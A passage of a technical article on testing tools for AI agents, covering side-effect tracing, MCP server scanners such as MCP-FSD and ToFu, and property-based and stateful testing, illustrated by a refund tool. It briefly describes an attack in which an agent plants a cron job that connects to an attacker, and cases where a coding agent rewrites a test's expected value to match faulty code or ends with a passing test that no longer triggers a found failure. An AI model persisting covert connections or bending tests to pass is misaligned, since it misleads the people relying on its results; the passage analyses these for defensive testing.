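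*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tracing slowed a coding agent on three tasks. AgentSight lengthened the tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%, and the paper's own tracer, also called AgentLoupe, lengthened them by 4.5% to 8.0%.

A change log can also show what happened between two database snapshots. Garfinkel and colleagues distinguish comparing two states from tracking changes as they occur, and give the example of MySQL, which keeps copies of a database up to date by sending them each statement that changes data. Suppose refund_charge first sets the balance to 0 and then corrects it to 30, committing each step separately. Both snapshots are correct, and only the log contains the 0. While the balance was 0, another refund on the charge would have failed.

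The closed-world check still works on encrypted network traffic because it needs only the destinations. Garfinkel and colleagues observe that an analyst who cannot read the contents can still compare destinations, ports and packet sizes.

An outside service's own records matter most when the tool is supposed to change something in that service. The payment company Stripe creates an event whenever a refund is created or changed, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*. For a tool like refund_charge, these events are much better evidence that Stripe accepted a refund than a row the tool itself wrote in the shop's database.

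A test also needs somewhere to observe each required effect, or it can't detect when one is missing. One AgentDojo tool invites a user to Slack and takes an email address for the invitation. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that its code never uses the address. The simulated environment has no field for that email, so comparing states can't reveal the omission.

A shop testing its own tool can use all five channels. Someone testing another company's remote server usually can't, because the files, database and network connections are on the provider's machines. That tester can check the tool's responses and the records of any outside accounts it acts on. These may reveal a missing refund but will rarely reveal an extra contact.

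### How long to wait

The second snapshot shows only effects that have happened by the time it is taken. For a required effect, the harness can check repeatedly until the effect appears, and fail the call if a stated deadline passes first. For a forbidden effect, there is no such stopping point, because finding no contact in the first ten seconds does not rule out one in the eleventh.

Some effects, such as refunds, take days or weeks to complete. With Stripe, customers see the credit about 5 to 10 business days after the request, and money from a failed refund can take up to 30 days to be returned. The status "Refunded" means only that Stripe has initiated the refund, according to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*. Even after a bank transfer refund is marked "succeeded", the customer's bank may return the money, and the refund then goes back to waiting for the customer's details,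 as Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* explains. The refund fails if it is still waiting 45 days after it was created.

No routine test can wait that long. For check 3, the tester should count a refund in m as soon as the processor accepts it. The declaration should cover only that acceptance, because whether the money reaches the customer depends largely on the banks.

Many delayed effects leave an immediate trace. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent writes a script that connects to the attacker's machine, then adds an hourly entry for it to cron, the standard Linux scheduler. A harness that waited ten seconds would miss the connection, but its second snapshot would contain the new cron entry, which is an undeclared change. The snapshot would also show messages waiting in a queue. In a test environment, the tester can run pending jobs at once or move the clock forward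 to trigger them. A timer that exists only in the server's memory leaves no trace in cron or a queue, so a few runs should keep the server running for hours.

A late effect can also be hard to link to the call that caused it. AgentSight follows only the agent's own processes and matches events partly by how close together they occur, so it cannot link a script that runs later, outside those processes, to the agent that wrote it. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. It traced the script's delayed connection back to the original request, but Bao and colleagues tested only two cases and did not measure how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

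A sensible default is to measure how long the slowest effect takes to appear in trial runs, wait several times that long in ordinary tests, and occasionally run a longer test. Longer waits also pick up more background activity, which is another reason to make the control run equally long.

### Testing against an inferred boundary: MCP-FSD

Few tool descriptions state which files the tool may touch, so a tester who records every access may still have no declared limit to compare it with. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by inferring the limits. Its system, MCP-FSD, tests MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. Such a server typically has all of the user's file permissions, and approving a call does not restrict which files the server can open.

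The fault they looked for is a tool whose arguments can lead it to files outside its proper scope. Let Reach(t) be all the file accesses that an attacker could cause by influencing the arguments of tool t, and B(t, d) the accesses that its description and its deployment d justify. The tool is faulty if

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t, d)

which means that at least one reachable access is not a justified one. This is a failure of the right-hand inclusion in the definition of conformance, restricted to files and to arguments that an attacker can influence.

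To estimate B, MCP-FSD has a language model draft a permitted scope from the server's launch settings, the tool's description and the path arguments in the tool's schema. The system then adds paths that the tool's code appears to need, such as software libraries, and separates the places the tool may write to from those it may only read. For git_add, which prepares files for saving in the Git version control system, the draft allows the tool to read and write in the chosen workspace and to read the software it depends on.

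The method is partly circular because it takes paths from the code, so a private file that the code always reads could end up inside the scope. Inferring a contract from traces has a similar problem. The circularity matters less for this study, which aimed to find accesses that arguments can influence.

MCP-FSD next plants a marker file with fake credentials outside the scope and a harmless file inside it. It then runs three cases:

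| Call | Sandbox enforcing the scope | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the marker outside the scope | Off | The response contains the fake credentials |
| Ordinary call on the file inside the scope | On | The call succeeds and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| The out-of-scope call again, unchanged | On | The response does not contain the fake credentials |

The first case shows that the tool can reach and disclose the file. The second checks that the scope is not so narrow that the tool stops working, since the third case would then prove little. The third shows that enforcing the scope stops the disclosure. A language model generates the arguments for the out-of-scope call, adjusting their form to the tool's schema and earlier responses until the call reaches the marker or the attempts run out.

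Anthropic's Git server had a fault in its git_add tool that a later release fixed. The response to git_add showed no sign of the fault. The credentials appeared only when a second tool displayed the staged changes, so MCP-FSD had to replay both calls. With the sandbox on, the operating system blocked access to the marker.

The researchers started from nine registries and narrowed the field in stages:

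| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in the catalogue | 21,097 |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local open-source servers selected for measurement | 7,222 |
| Servers that started and went through classification | 4,806 |
| Servers with results from code analysis | 4,292 |
| Servers that the analysis flagged | 2,818 |
| Faults confirmed in all three cases | 150 |

The final row counts combinations of a tool and an inferred scope, while the rows above it count listings or servers, so dividing 150 by 21,097 does not give the share of faulty servers. The evidence for 136 of the 150 was an exact match with the planted credentials. For the other 14, it was a different sign, such as a write or a change in the form of the response.

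The most visible limitation of the results comes from servers that would not start. In the measurement stage, 86.3% of Python servers started, compared with 23.5% of Go servers and 11.9% of Rust servers. Python and Node, the JavaScript platform, account for 97% of the remaining servers, so the study provides little evidence about servers in other languages.

The main test also depends on responses. A response that contains the planted credentials is strong evidence that the tool read the file, but the lack of such a response proves very little. In a separate case study of a server called mcp-architect, Huang and colleagues got a tool to write a file outside its storage directory. Detecting this required checking the file system, because a tool can write a file without returning any file contents. The study did not search systematically for unauthorised writes or deletions.

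A more basic problem is that nobody has measured how accurate the inferred boundaries are. The three conditions can't reveal a wrong boundary, because they all rely on it. Suppose a tool is meant to read any file the user names, but the model drafts a scope that covers only the workspace. The tool will read the marker with the sandbox off, work normally inside the workspace, and fail to read the marker with the sandbox on. It meets all three conditions and counts as faulty, although it did what its provider intended. A scope that is too wide hides real faults. The 150 cases are therefore best understood as violations of a plausible boundary, and someone still needs to confirm in each case that the provider meant to impose it.

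### The WebAssembly alternative

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also plants marked values and searches responses for them, but it can run a tool as WebAssembly, a portable program format. The sandbox gives the program selected environment variables and one directory, and by default it blocks or controls network access. The tester therefore decides in advance what the tool can reach. MCP-FSD instead has to work out a scope for each tool and impose it on the original program with the operating system's sandbox.

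But most real servers aren't available in this form, so the scanner ran them mainly in their original form, which needs a separate sandbox for safety. It could prepare 91 of 100 popular repositories for scanning, and it completed scans of 35. In a second pass, it ran 33 of these again with more calls, and marked values appeared in the responses of 12. Some of these findings are harmless, such as an error message that repeats an invalid name from the request.

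Tan and colleagues also compared declared with observed network activity in those 33 repositories. Five declared it and showed it, 14 declared it but did not show it, ten did neither, and four showed network activity that their descriptions did not mention. In one example, the scanner called a desktop configuration tool and recorded blocked connections to an outside host that supports a web browser. A control run could show whether the tool made these connections or the server makes them whenever it starts.

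The scanner is less suited to tools like refund_charge. It skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they create, update or delete things, and its main evidence is again the response. In a controlled test on 30 small programs, it raised no false alarms and missed two of the 18 expected findings. Both misses involved programs built to signal to an outside machine, and the programs' output showed no sign of the signal.

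### An undeclared contact in refund_charge

Suppose refund_charge has the same kind of fault. A developer has added code that sends the customer's email address and the refund amount to an analytics company, without updating the declaration. The tester calls refund_charge(ch_81, 20, k1) with a balance of 50, using snapshots of the shop's systems, the processor's test account and a network capture.

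| Source | Record after subtracting the control run | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Confirmation of the new refund record for 20 dollars | 4 passes |
| Snapshots | One new refund record under k1; balance goes from 50 to 30; no other differences outside the ignored locations | 1, 2 and 5 pass |
| Processor's test account | One new refund of 20 dollars | 3 passes |
| Network capture | Connections to the processor and to an analytics host | 6 fails |

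The response and every stored value are correct. The fault appears only in the network record, although a system-call trace would also have contained the connection if the tester had run one. Pysklo and colleagues leave analytics out of their replicas because, they say, agents cannot see it and it is irrelevant to grading them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a test of the tool, leaving analytics out would remove the only evidence of the fault.

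The contact alone is enough to fail check 6. Because the traffic is encrypted, the capture does not show whether it includes customer data. To find out, the tester can give the test customer an invented email address that occurs nowhere else and record what the tool passes to the encryption library. If the address is in the text meant for the analytics host, the tool is disclosing it.

Two details of the set-up could hide the fault. The analytics code may collect events and send them once a minute, so a five-second wait would end too early. The server may also report its own health to the same analytics host even when nobody calls the tool. The control run then includes traffic to that host, so subtracting by destination removes the host from the results. Switching off the health reports during tests or comparing the contents of the messages solves this second problem.

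The harness could also block every host except the processor and record the attempted connection without letting any data out. But the tool might behave differently when the connection fails, so the tester should also run it against a stand-in for the analytics host.

The failed check does not show whether the code or the declaration should change. Bellibatlu and colleagues count correcting the description as a repair, as well as correcting the code. If the shop wants the analytics, it can add the host to the declaration, and the tool will pass check 6. Customers' addresses will still go to the analytics company, but anyone deciding whether to use the tool can find that out.

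## Generating single calls with property-based testing

A check can catch a fault only if the test includes a call that triggers it. Testers who pick calls by hand tend to choose ones like refund_charge(ch_81, 20, k1), where the amount is a round number of dollars well within the balance. In property-based testing, a program generates the inputs and checks that one general rule holds for all of them.

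The method began with *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a Haskell library of about 300 lines. The tester writes a property, such as "reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first". QuickCheck tries the property on 100 random pairs of lists and reports any pair that breaks it. When Claessen and Hughes put the two reversed lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample, the lists [2] and [−2, 1], on its first attempt.

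Besides the property, such a test needs a generator, which draws the inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each result passes. For a tool, the generator has to draw the state s as well as the arguments x. The test then samples from the claim

for all x and s: if P(x, s) holds, then Q(x, s, r, s′) holds

where P and Q are the precondition and postcondition from the tool's contract. Generating more inputs does not make up for a weak Q. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a sorting function. If the property requires only that the output be in order, a function that drops elements passes on every list.

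### Three checks in pseudocode

In the pseudocode below, reset(s) builds the state, and snapshot() waits for delayed effects and then records every location outside N, the set of ignored locations. The control run is left out for brevity.

```
read-only check, for each generated (x, s):
    reset(s)
    before = snapshot()
    call(x)
    require snapshot() == before

repeat-call check, for each generated (x, s):
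    reset(s)
    call(x)
    first = snapshot()
    call(x) five more times
    require snapshot() == first

frame check, for each generated (x, s):
    reset(s)
    before = snapshot()
    call(x)
    after = snapshot()
    for each location l in before or after:
        if l is not in W(x, s):
            require after[l] == before[l]
```

The read-only check is the frame check with an empty W, the set of locations that the call may change.

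The harness has to reset the tool's state before each generated case. Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python, runs 100 cases per test by default, and its *API Reference* warns that some set-up code in pytest, a popular test runner, runs once for the whole test and not once per case. If the harness reset refund_charge's state there, the second case would start with the keys and balances left by the first. Hypothesis also gives each case 200 milliseconds by default, so a tester who waits for delayed effects has to lift that limit.

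All three checks pass if the tool rejects the call, because a rejected call normally changes nothing. A tester can therefore get 100 passes from a tool that rejected every call.

### From a schema to a generator

An MCP tool's argument schema is written in JSON Schema, a standard format, so a program can turn it into a generator of valid arguments. The Python package *hypothesis-jsonschema* does this with one function, from_schema. Given a schema for an integer from 0 to 10, it returns a generator of integers in that range.

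Malformed schemas rarely prevent a program from generating calls. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found no fatal schema violations. However, 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. A program can still generate calls to those tools, but the properties it checks have to come from their descriptions.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo (2021), in *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas*, used the package in Schemathesis, a program that tests web services from their published schemas. Schemathesis can generate inputs that break the schema, to check that the service rejects them. They compared eight such testing programs on 16 open-source services. On each service where Schemathesis did best, it found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many distinct defects as the runner-up.

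Many inputs that fit the schema never reach the tool's main logic. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo explain that services have rules a schema cannot express, such as database constraints or the order of two timestamps. The schema of `refund_charge` can require `charge_id` to be a string and `amount` to be a positive number, but it cannot require that the charge exist or that the amount fit within the balance, because both depend on the system's current state. A randomly generated string will almost never match the ID of a real charge.

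Claessen and Hughes ran into a similar problem when they tested a function that inserts an element into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order. All 100 remaining cases passed, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had one element. Only 19 cases used a longer list, because a short random list is much more likely to be in order than a long one.

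They found this by having QuickCheck count the cases by length. Hypothesis can produce similar counts, and it warns if a test discards too many cases. Schemathesis warns if at least 10% of requests to an operation return "not found", or if at least 10% return other client errors, not counting those about access rights. A harness for refund_charge should label each call as refused by the tool, refused by the processor or refunded, and print the totals.

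The totals depend heavily on how the generator picks its values. In this table the charge has a balance of 50 dollars, and the generator draws whole amounts with equal probability:

| Generator | Refunds in 100 calls |
|---|---|
| Random text as charge_id | About 0 |
| Real charge, amount from 1 to 1,000 | About 5 |
| Real charge, amount from 1 to 50 | 100 |
| Real charge, amount from 1 to 50 in 80% of calls and above 50 in the rest | About 80 |

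The last generator is the most useful, because check 11 needs some amounts that the tool must refuse.

Building valid inputs directly is usually much better than discarding invalid ones. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, compared the two approaches on programs with planted bugs. For one kind of search tree, generators that made arbitrary trees and discarded the invalid ones failed to solve half of the 58 test tasks in all three libraries tested. A QuickCheck generator that built each tree by inserting elements one at a time solved all 58, each within a second.

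For refund_charge, the tester can likewise create a real charge in the processor's test account during the reset, then draw an amount to suit its balance. A tester without access to the shop's systems can supply the IDs of known charges instead. Schemathesis accepts such values in a configuration file and can also reuse values the service has returned from other operations, according to Schemathesis' *data generation*.

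### A refund a hundred times too large

Suppose the payment processor expects amounts in a currency's smallest unit. For a refund of 20 dollars, refund_charge has to send 2,000, the number of cents. Its code multiplies every amount by 100. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit, so for a refund of 317 yen the tool sends 31,700, and the customer receives 31,700 yen.

The tool has no currency argument. The currency belongs to the charge, which is part of the state, so a generator made from the schema alone can't vary it. The tester has to write a generator that draws a currency, a balance, an amount no greater than the balance, and a key. The reset then creates a charge with that currency and balance.

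Shrinking is the automatic search for a simpler input that still fails. A random counterexample usually contains a lot of irrelevant detail. In an example from Keles and colleagues, a failing tree had 31 nodes, of which only one was needed to trigger the bug. For the refund, the search could go like this:

| Attempt | Currency | Balance | Amount | Paid out | Check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated case | Yen | 48,210 | 317 | 31,700 | Fails |
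| Reduce the amount | Yen | 48,210 | 1 | 100 | Fails |
| Reduce the balance | Yen | 100 | 1 | 100 | Fails |
| Reduce it again | Yen | 99 | 1 | 0 (processor refuses) | Does not apply |
| Change the currency | Dollars | 100 | 1 | 1 | Passes |

The last two attempts do not reproduce the failure, so the tester sees the third: a balance of 100 yen, a refund of 1 yen and a payout of 100 yen. The factor of 100 is now obvious, unlike in the original numbers. Only check 3 fails. The shop's refund record, its charge balance and the confirmation all reflect the amount the agent asked for, and the error appears only in the processor's test account.

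QuickCheck shrinks the finished values, so it might cut the balance to 100 while the amount is still 317, which makes the request invalid. Hypothesis shrinks the random choices behind the values and runs the generator again, so the amount always fits the balance. Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck with two Haskell libraries that take the second approach, Hedgehog and Falsify, and neither approach was consistently better. Shrinking needs inputs that still fail the test. With generators that built only valid inputs, 26% to 56% of Hedgehog's shrinking attempts produced one, compared with 5% to 12% of QuickCheck's and about 2% to 3% of Falsify's. Wasted attempts took little time in their small programs but would take much longer with a slow tool. If a call and its reset take five seconds, 200 attempts take almost 17 minutes.

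**Refusals can hide this fault.** The processor refuses to pay out more than the remaining charge, so with a balance of 48,210 yen it refuses any requested amount above 482. If the generator draws amounts evenly up to the balance, about 99% of the yen cases end in a refusal. In those cases the tool returns an error, nothing changes, and check 11 passes.

One test in Naziri and colleagues' study has the same weakness. It discards any query that PostgreSQL rejects, so it cannot detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. The test for refund_charge should decide in advance whether the processor will refuse, and treat any other refusal of a permitted amount as a failure. Nearly every yen case then fails. The harness should report these unexpected refusals separately from the overpayment. Otherwise, the shrinker may choose a refusal as its final example and hide the overpayment, which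 is more serious.

A generator that draws only dollar amounts will never find the defect, because multiplying by 100 is correct for dollars. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a generator can produce every natural number but returns 0 half the time and almost never a number above 30, so it will miss bugs that need large numbers. Likewise, if the refund generator copies charges from sales records in which one in 500 is in yen, most runs of 100 cases will contain no yen charges.

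The tester should give each currency a fixed share of the cases and count the cases per currency afterwards. The currencies should include the Kuwaiti dinar, which is divided into 1,000 smaller units, because the same code refunds a tenth of the right amount in dinars.

To replay a failure, the tester can start the generator from the same seed, the number that determines its random choices. Hypothesis then produces the same examples, as long as nothing else varies, such as timing or external state. The processor assigns a new ID to each test charge, so the generator should choose the currency and balance, and the reset should supply the ID.

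Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and tries them first in the next run. An upgrade can invalidate the saved inputs, so Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* recommends writing important ones into the test itself. The refund of 1 yen on a balance of 100 belongs in the test for this reason.

### Properties written by language models

Someone still has to think of the properties, and language models can now do much of this work. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that tests Python code. It consists of a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with six steps:

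1. Identify the target, such as a module or a function.
2. Read its documentation and code.
3. Propose properties that this evidence supports, and look at the target's callers to learn which inputs it expects.
4. Write the properties as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests, and revise any whose failure looks like a false alarm.
6. Report the remaining failures as bugs.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They had a model score the reports, then reviewed 50 at random from the top 80%. Of these, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. After they improved the scoring, 18 of the 21 reports with the top score described real bugs.

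These shares are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70%, and the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. The share among all 984 reports is probably lower, since the sample left out the worst-scoring fifth. The researchers applied the 56% to all the reports when they estimated a cost of $9.93 per real bug, so their estimate is probably somewhat low for this experiment.

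They sent five of the bugs to maintainers, who merged three patches. One patch was for NumPy, a numerical library, which sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has no negative values. The maintainers of a date library replied that its function for calculating Easter can return a day other than Sunday by design, because it supports different calendars.

Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent, which they call Agentic-PBT, on ten larger programs: two each of deep learning libraries, databases, system programs, compilers and engines for running language models. They compared it with Proptest-AI, which gives a model the documentation of one function and asks for tests but never runs them. Both wrote tests for 30 documented features of each program. The results with Claude Opus 5 were:

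| | Agentic-PBT | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that could run | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Model cost | $671 | $646 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real faults in a sample of 30 failures | 9 (30%) | 4 (13%) |
| Estimated real faults in total | About 190 | About 170 |

The samples are too small to confirm a difference in accuracy. If the estimates are roughly right, Agentic-PBT and Proptest-AI found similar numbers of real faults, but a person would have to read twice as many failures from Proptest-AI. Agentic-PBT's tests also ran more of the code than Proptest-AI's in seven of the ten programs, and in all ten with a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

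The 30% and the earlier study's 56% measure different things. The earlier study sampled reports that the agent had already checked and another model run had ranked, while the later one sampled failures straight from the test runs.

In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on 742 features. A model discarded apparent false alarms and merged duplicates, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected three, and the other 68 were awaiting an answer. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. The low number of rejections reflects the human review as well as the quality of the tests.

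Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, like the yen refund, which a test without a property would have missed. Specialised testing programs reached more of the code in the compilers and PostgreSQL than Agentic-PBT did, but they covered whole programs, while Agentic-PBT concentrated on 30 features of each. MetaMut, one of the specialised programs, found 23 distinct compiler crashes and Agentic-PBT found four, with none in common. The two kinds of testing find different faults, so it is worth using both if time allows.

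Some documented behaviour is hard to check because the program's output doesn't show it. The manual for cronie, a job scheduler, specifies which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the output doesn't show how cronie read a given line. Agentic-PBT got round this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum, before the line in question, so that cronie would produce an error if it read that line as another setting. A tester who cannot see a tool's database may need similar tricks.

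The other lesson is to keep the agent's reports as well as its final tests. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test passed because it no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure.

### When the property comes from the code

A model that reads the code under test may copy a fault into the property. Suppose a model reads refund_charge and writes the property "the processor receives 100 times the amount". The tool satisfies this property in every currency, so the test passes even though customers who paid in yen receive a hundred times too much. Contracts inferred from traces of earlier calls have the same weakness.

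The fault can also enter the tests later, when the agent revises them. The original test may correctly expect a payout of 317 yen. When that test fails, the agent looks at the code, decides that multiplying by 100 is intended, and changes the expected payout to 31,700 yen.

Maaz and colleagues instruct their agent to test only properties with explicit support in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. This helps, although a comment can repeat the developer's mistake. Naziri and colleagues traced the properties in a sample of 500 tests and estimated that 78% came from documentation and 14% from code. For the engines that run language models, the share from code was 38%. These figures are rough, because models did most of the labelling and two of them agreed on the kind of source for only 75% of the tests they both labelled.

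One of the cronie tests shows the advantage of taking expected results from an independent source. According to the manual, "*/2" in the weekday field means every second day starting from Sunday, so the job should not run on a Monday. Agentic-PBT wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the model's results with the program's. For a period starting on a Sunday, the program listed midnight on Monday, but the model did not. If the agent had worked out the expected times from the program's code, both lists would have included that Monday.

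Properties taken from code can still reveal contradictions within it, such as a record that changes when it is saved and loaded again, but they cannot show that the code does what its users were promised. As with contracts, the oracle should therefore come from the declaration alone. It is safer to use the code to choose inputs. For example, if the code treats refunds above 1,000 dollars differently, the generator should include some refunds above that amount.

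Documentation can also mislead a model. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that LookupDict, a class in the Python library requests, did not behave like a dictionary, although its maintainer had already explained that it was not meant to. This problem is smaller in conformance testing, which checks a tool against its declaration, whatever the developer intended.

### ToFu: generated calls to 273 MCP servers

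*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) used generated tests to look for security faults in MCP tools on a large scale. Its system avoids much of the circularity because its checks come from a fixed set of 74, most of them based on known types of software weakness. A language model reads each tool's description and schema, selects the checks that apply and suggests initial inputs, but does not judge the results. The system then varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool, keeping them within the schema and favouring those that reach new code.

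ToFu has two kinds of oracle. For tools written in Python, it records operations such as opening a file or a network connection while the tool runs. A check can then test whether each opened file is in the directory the tool is allowed to use. Like the frame check, this tests observed effects.

The second kind needs only the input and the response, so it also works when the tool's operations are not visible. For each selected check, the model specifies beforehand whether the tool should reject an unsafe input, return a harmless value such as an empty list, or accept the input because that is the tool's purpose. A tool that runs scripts, for example, has to accept them. If the tool should reject the input but returns successfully, ToFu reports a violation. This evidence is weaker because a tool can accept a strange input and still handle it safely.

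The researchers started from 13,875 catalogue entries and ended with 273 servers on which at least one call succeeded. Those servers offered 3,405 tools. ToFu flagged 508 possible bugs. The researchers reproduced them and read the code, rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers:

| Fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Response repeats unsafe input without neutralising it | 115 |
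| Access to files outside the permitted directory | 64 |
| Input can forge or corrupt log entries | 58 |
| Server can be made to contact unintended addresses | 7 |
| Data leaves the system | 5 |
| Input runs as an operating system command | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

About 80% of the flagged cases, counting duplicates, were real, a much higher share than in the studies of model-written properties. The fixed checks are also much narrower. They look for weaknesses that many tools share, so finding the yen fault would still require a postcondition written for refunds.

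Selecting checks for each tool avoided false reports but missed some real bugs. When Ananto and colleagues applied all 74 checks to every tool, the number of reports more than doubled. Among the reports on tools that ToFu had not flagged before, over 90% were false. This run also found 13 real bugs that the normal procedure had missed.

The 343 affected tools are 10% of the 3,405, but the rate is higher among the tools ToFu could test, because it executed only about 1,500 tools in three repeat runs. On one server for Google's office software, only one tool worked without a Google account. Ananto and colleagues conclude that difficulty reaching a tool's code limits ToFu more than lack of time does. Of the servers that other scanners flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, stopped responding, or rejected every input before their main code ran. Test accounts and valid IDs would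 therefore probably help more than longer runs.

The three repeat runs found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. A tool that passes one 60-second run may fail the next, so a tester should use several seeds.

Generated calls can damage the machine that makes them. During the study, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it did not own, and a third started processes without limit. Even a tool declared read-only should run in a sandbox until it has passed its tests.

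ToFu makes each call separately, so it can miss a fault that appears only after an earlier call has created or changed something.

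## Testing sequences, concurrent calls and failures

Suppose refund_charge looks for a used key only in the charge's most recent refund record. It correctly handles a refund under k1 and an immediate repeat. But after a second refund under k2, it treats a repeat of k1 as a new request. The payment processor recognises k1 and pays nothing, but the tool adds another refund record and lowers the balance again, so the customer can no longer claim that money. A harness that resets the tool before every call will never trigger this fault.

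### Generating sequences of calls

Stateful property-based testing generates whole sequences. The tester first writes a state model, a small program that keeps track of what the tool's state should be. For refund_charge, it needs only the balance of each charge and a table of used keys, with the charge, amount and confirmation for each. The tester then defines commands, each with a precondition that determines when the generator may choose it:

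| Command | Precondition | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Create a charge | None | A new balance |
| Refund under a new key | A charge has a positive balance | Confirmation, one new record, lower balance |
| Repeat an earlier refund | A key is in use | Original confirmation, no change |
| Reuse a key with another amount | A key is in use | Error, no change |
| Ask for more than the balance | A charge exists | Error, no change |
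| Restart the server | None | No change |

The test then runs as follows:

1. Reset the tool and the state model.
2. Choose a random command whose precondition holds, and draw its arguments.
3. Carry out the command on both the tool and the state model.
4. Compare the tool's response and observed state with the state model's.
5. Continue from step 2 until the two differ or the sequence reaches its maximum length.
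6. If they differ, remove commands and simplify arguments for as long as the sequence still fails.

The shrinker must recheck the preconditions after each removal, because a repeat of k1 is invalid once the original refund has been removed. For the fault above, a sequence of 40 commands might shrink to four: create a charge of 3 dollars, refund 1 dollar under k1, refund 1 dollar under k2, and repeat k1. The balance should stay at 1 dollar, but it falls to 0. The restart command tests for a different fault, in which the tool keeps its used keys only in memory.

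Later commands usually need IDs from earlier responses. Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss (2026), in *From Stories to Bugs*, generated tests for four web services from their published interface descriptions. Long sequences of dependent requests confirmed all 11 kinds of business-logic fault in the study, while a basic set of sequences from the same generator confirmed none. In a separate comparison, all 250 dependent operations were valid when the tests carried IDs and relationships forward, and none of 250 were valid without them.

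### Reference models for Amazon S3

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to ShardStore, software that stores customers' data on disks for Amazon's S3 storage service. ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of code, and its state models, which the team calls reference models, have 450 lines. The reference model for the index of stored data is an ordinary hash table in memory, while the real index is a complicated structure spread across the disk.

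The commands read and write data, and run background jobs such as reclaiming disk space and rebooting. These jobs do nothing in the reference model, so if the stored data differ after one of them, something is wrong. The generator usually reads keys it wrote earlier. The team runs tens of millions of random sequences before every deployment.

One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 KiB. The shrinker reduced it to six operations, with one crash and two writes totalling 2 bytes. The fault was in the reference model, which the test had not updated correctly after a crash. A mismatch shows only that the implementation and the model differ, so someone still has to decide which is wrong.

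The whole effort, which also covered crashes and concurrent operations, stopped 16 issues from reaching production. It missed another, which a colleague found by reading the code. The fault was in code that runs when requested data is not in the cache, and every test used a cache so large that this rarely happened. After the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the fault. Testers of agent tools should likewise shrink the tools' caches, queues and page sizes so that short sequences can fill them.

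Two specialists worked on the first version for nine months, and a third worked with them for three of those months. A tool whose state is as simple as refund_charge's should take far less work, although setting up the processor's test account and the resets may take longer than writing the state model.

### When the tester cannot see every action

The ShardStore team could inspect the stored data after each operation, but testers can't see much of what a remote service does. In *Mysteries of Dropbox* (2016), Hughes, Pierce and colleagues tested such a service, which copies files between a user's computers in the background. They used a single file and usually three virtual machines. Each command read, wrote or deleted the file on one machine, or waited until the file's state was the same on all of them.

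The harness could observe the file on each machine but not the uploads and downloads, so it kept a set of possible states. Each state specified the server's copy, each machine's copy, which machines had unsent changes and which had not yet received the server's latest version. After every observation, the harness added all the states that unseen uploads and downloads could have produced, then discarded those that contradicted the observation. If no state was left, the test failed. With three machines, up to 262,144 states could follow from any one state, but the researchers almost never saw more than 1,000 in a test.

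The first failures exposed gaps in the state model. When two machines independently wrote the same text, the model predicted a conflict, but Dropbox reported none. Hughes and colleagues considered Dropbox's behavior sensible and amended the model. They could do so because they had no precise specification to test against. An agent tool, however, has a declaration, which should settle such disagreements.

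Further tests found behaviour that Dropbox had probably not intended. A deleted file could come back, even when only one machine was changing it. Dropbox could also lose data in a short sequence:

1. Machine 2 creates the file with the text "b".
2. Machine 1 receives it and immediately changes the text to "a".
3. Dropbox never sends "a" to machine 2.

If machine 2 then writes something else, the new text replaces "a" on machine 1 without a conflict warning. Dropbox reproduced the problems and said it was developing fixes. It believed that no user had lost data this way, because the local edit had to fall within the same second as the remote change and leave the file size unchanged. The same tests found lost changes in ownCloud, an open-source alternative, and nothing unexpected in Google Drive.

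Failures that depend on timing are hard to shrink, because a shorter sequence may pass by luck. The researchers ran each random test three times and each shortened sequence 20 times, counting a test as failed if any run failed. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, all three runs pass 73% of the time, and all 20 pass 12% of the time. Shrinking one failure took 10 to 20 minutes.

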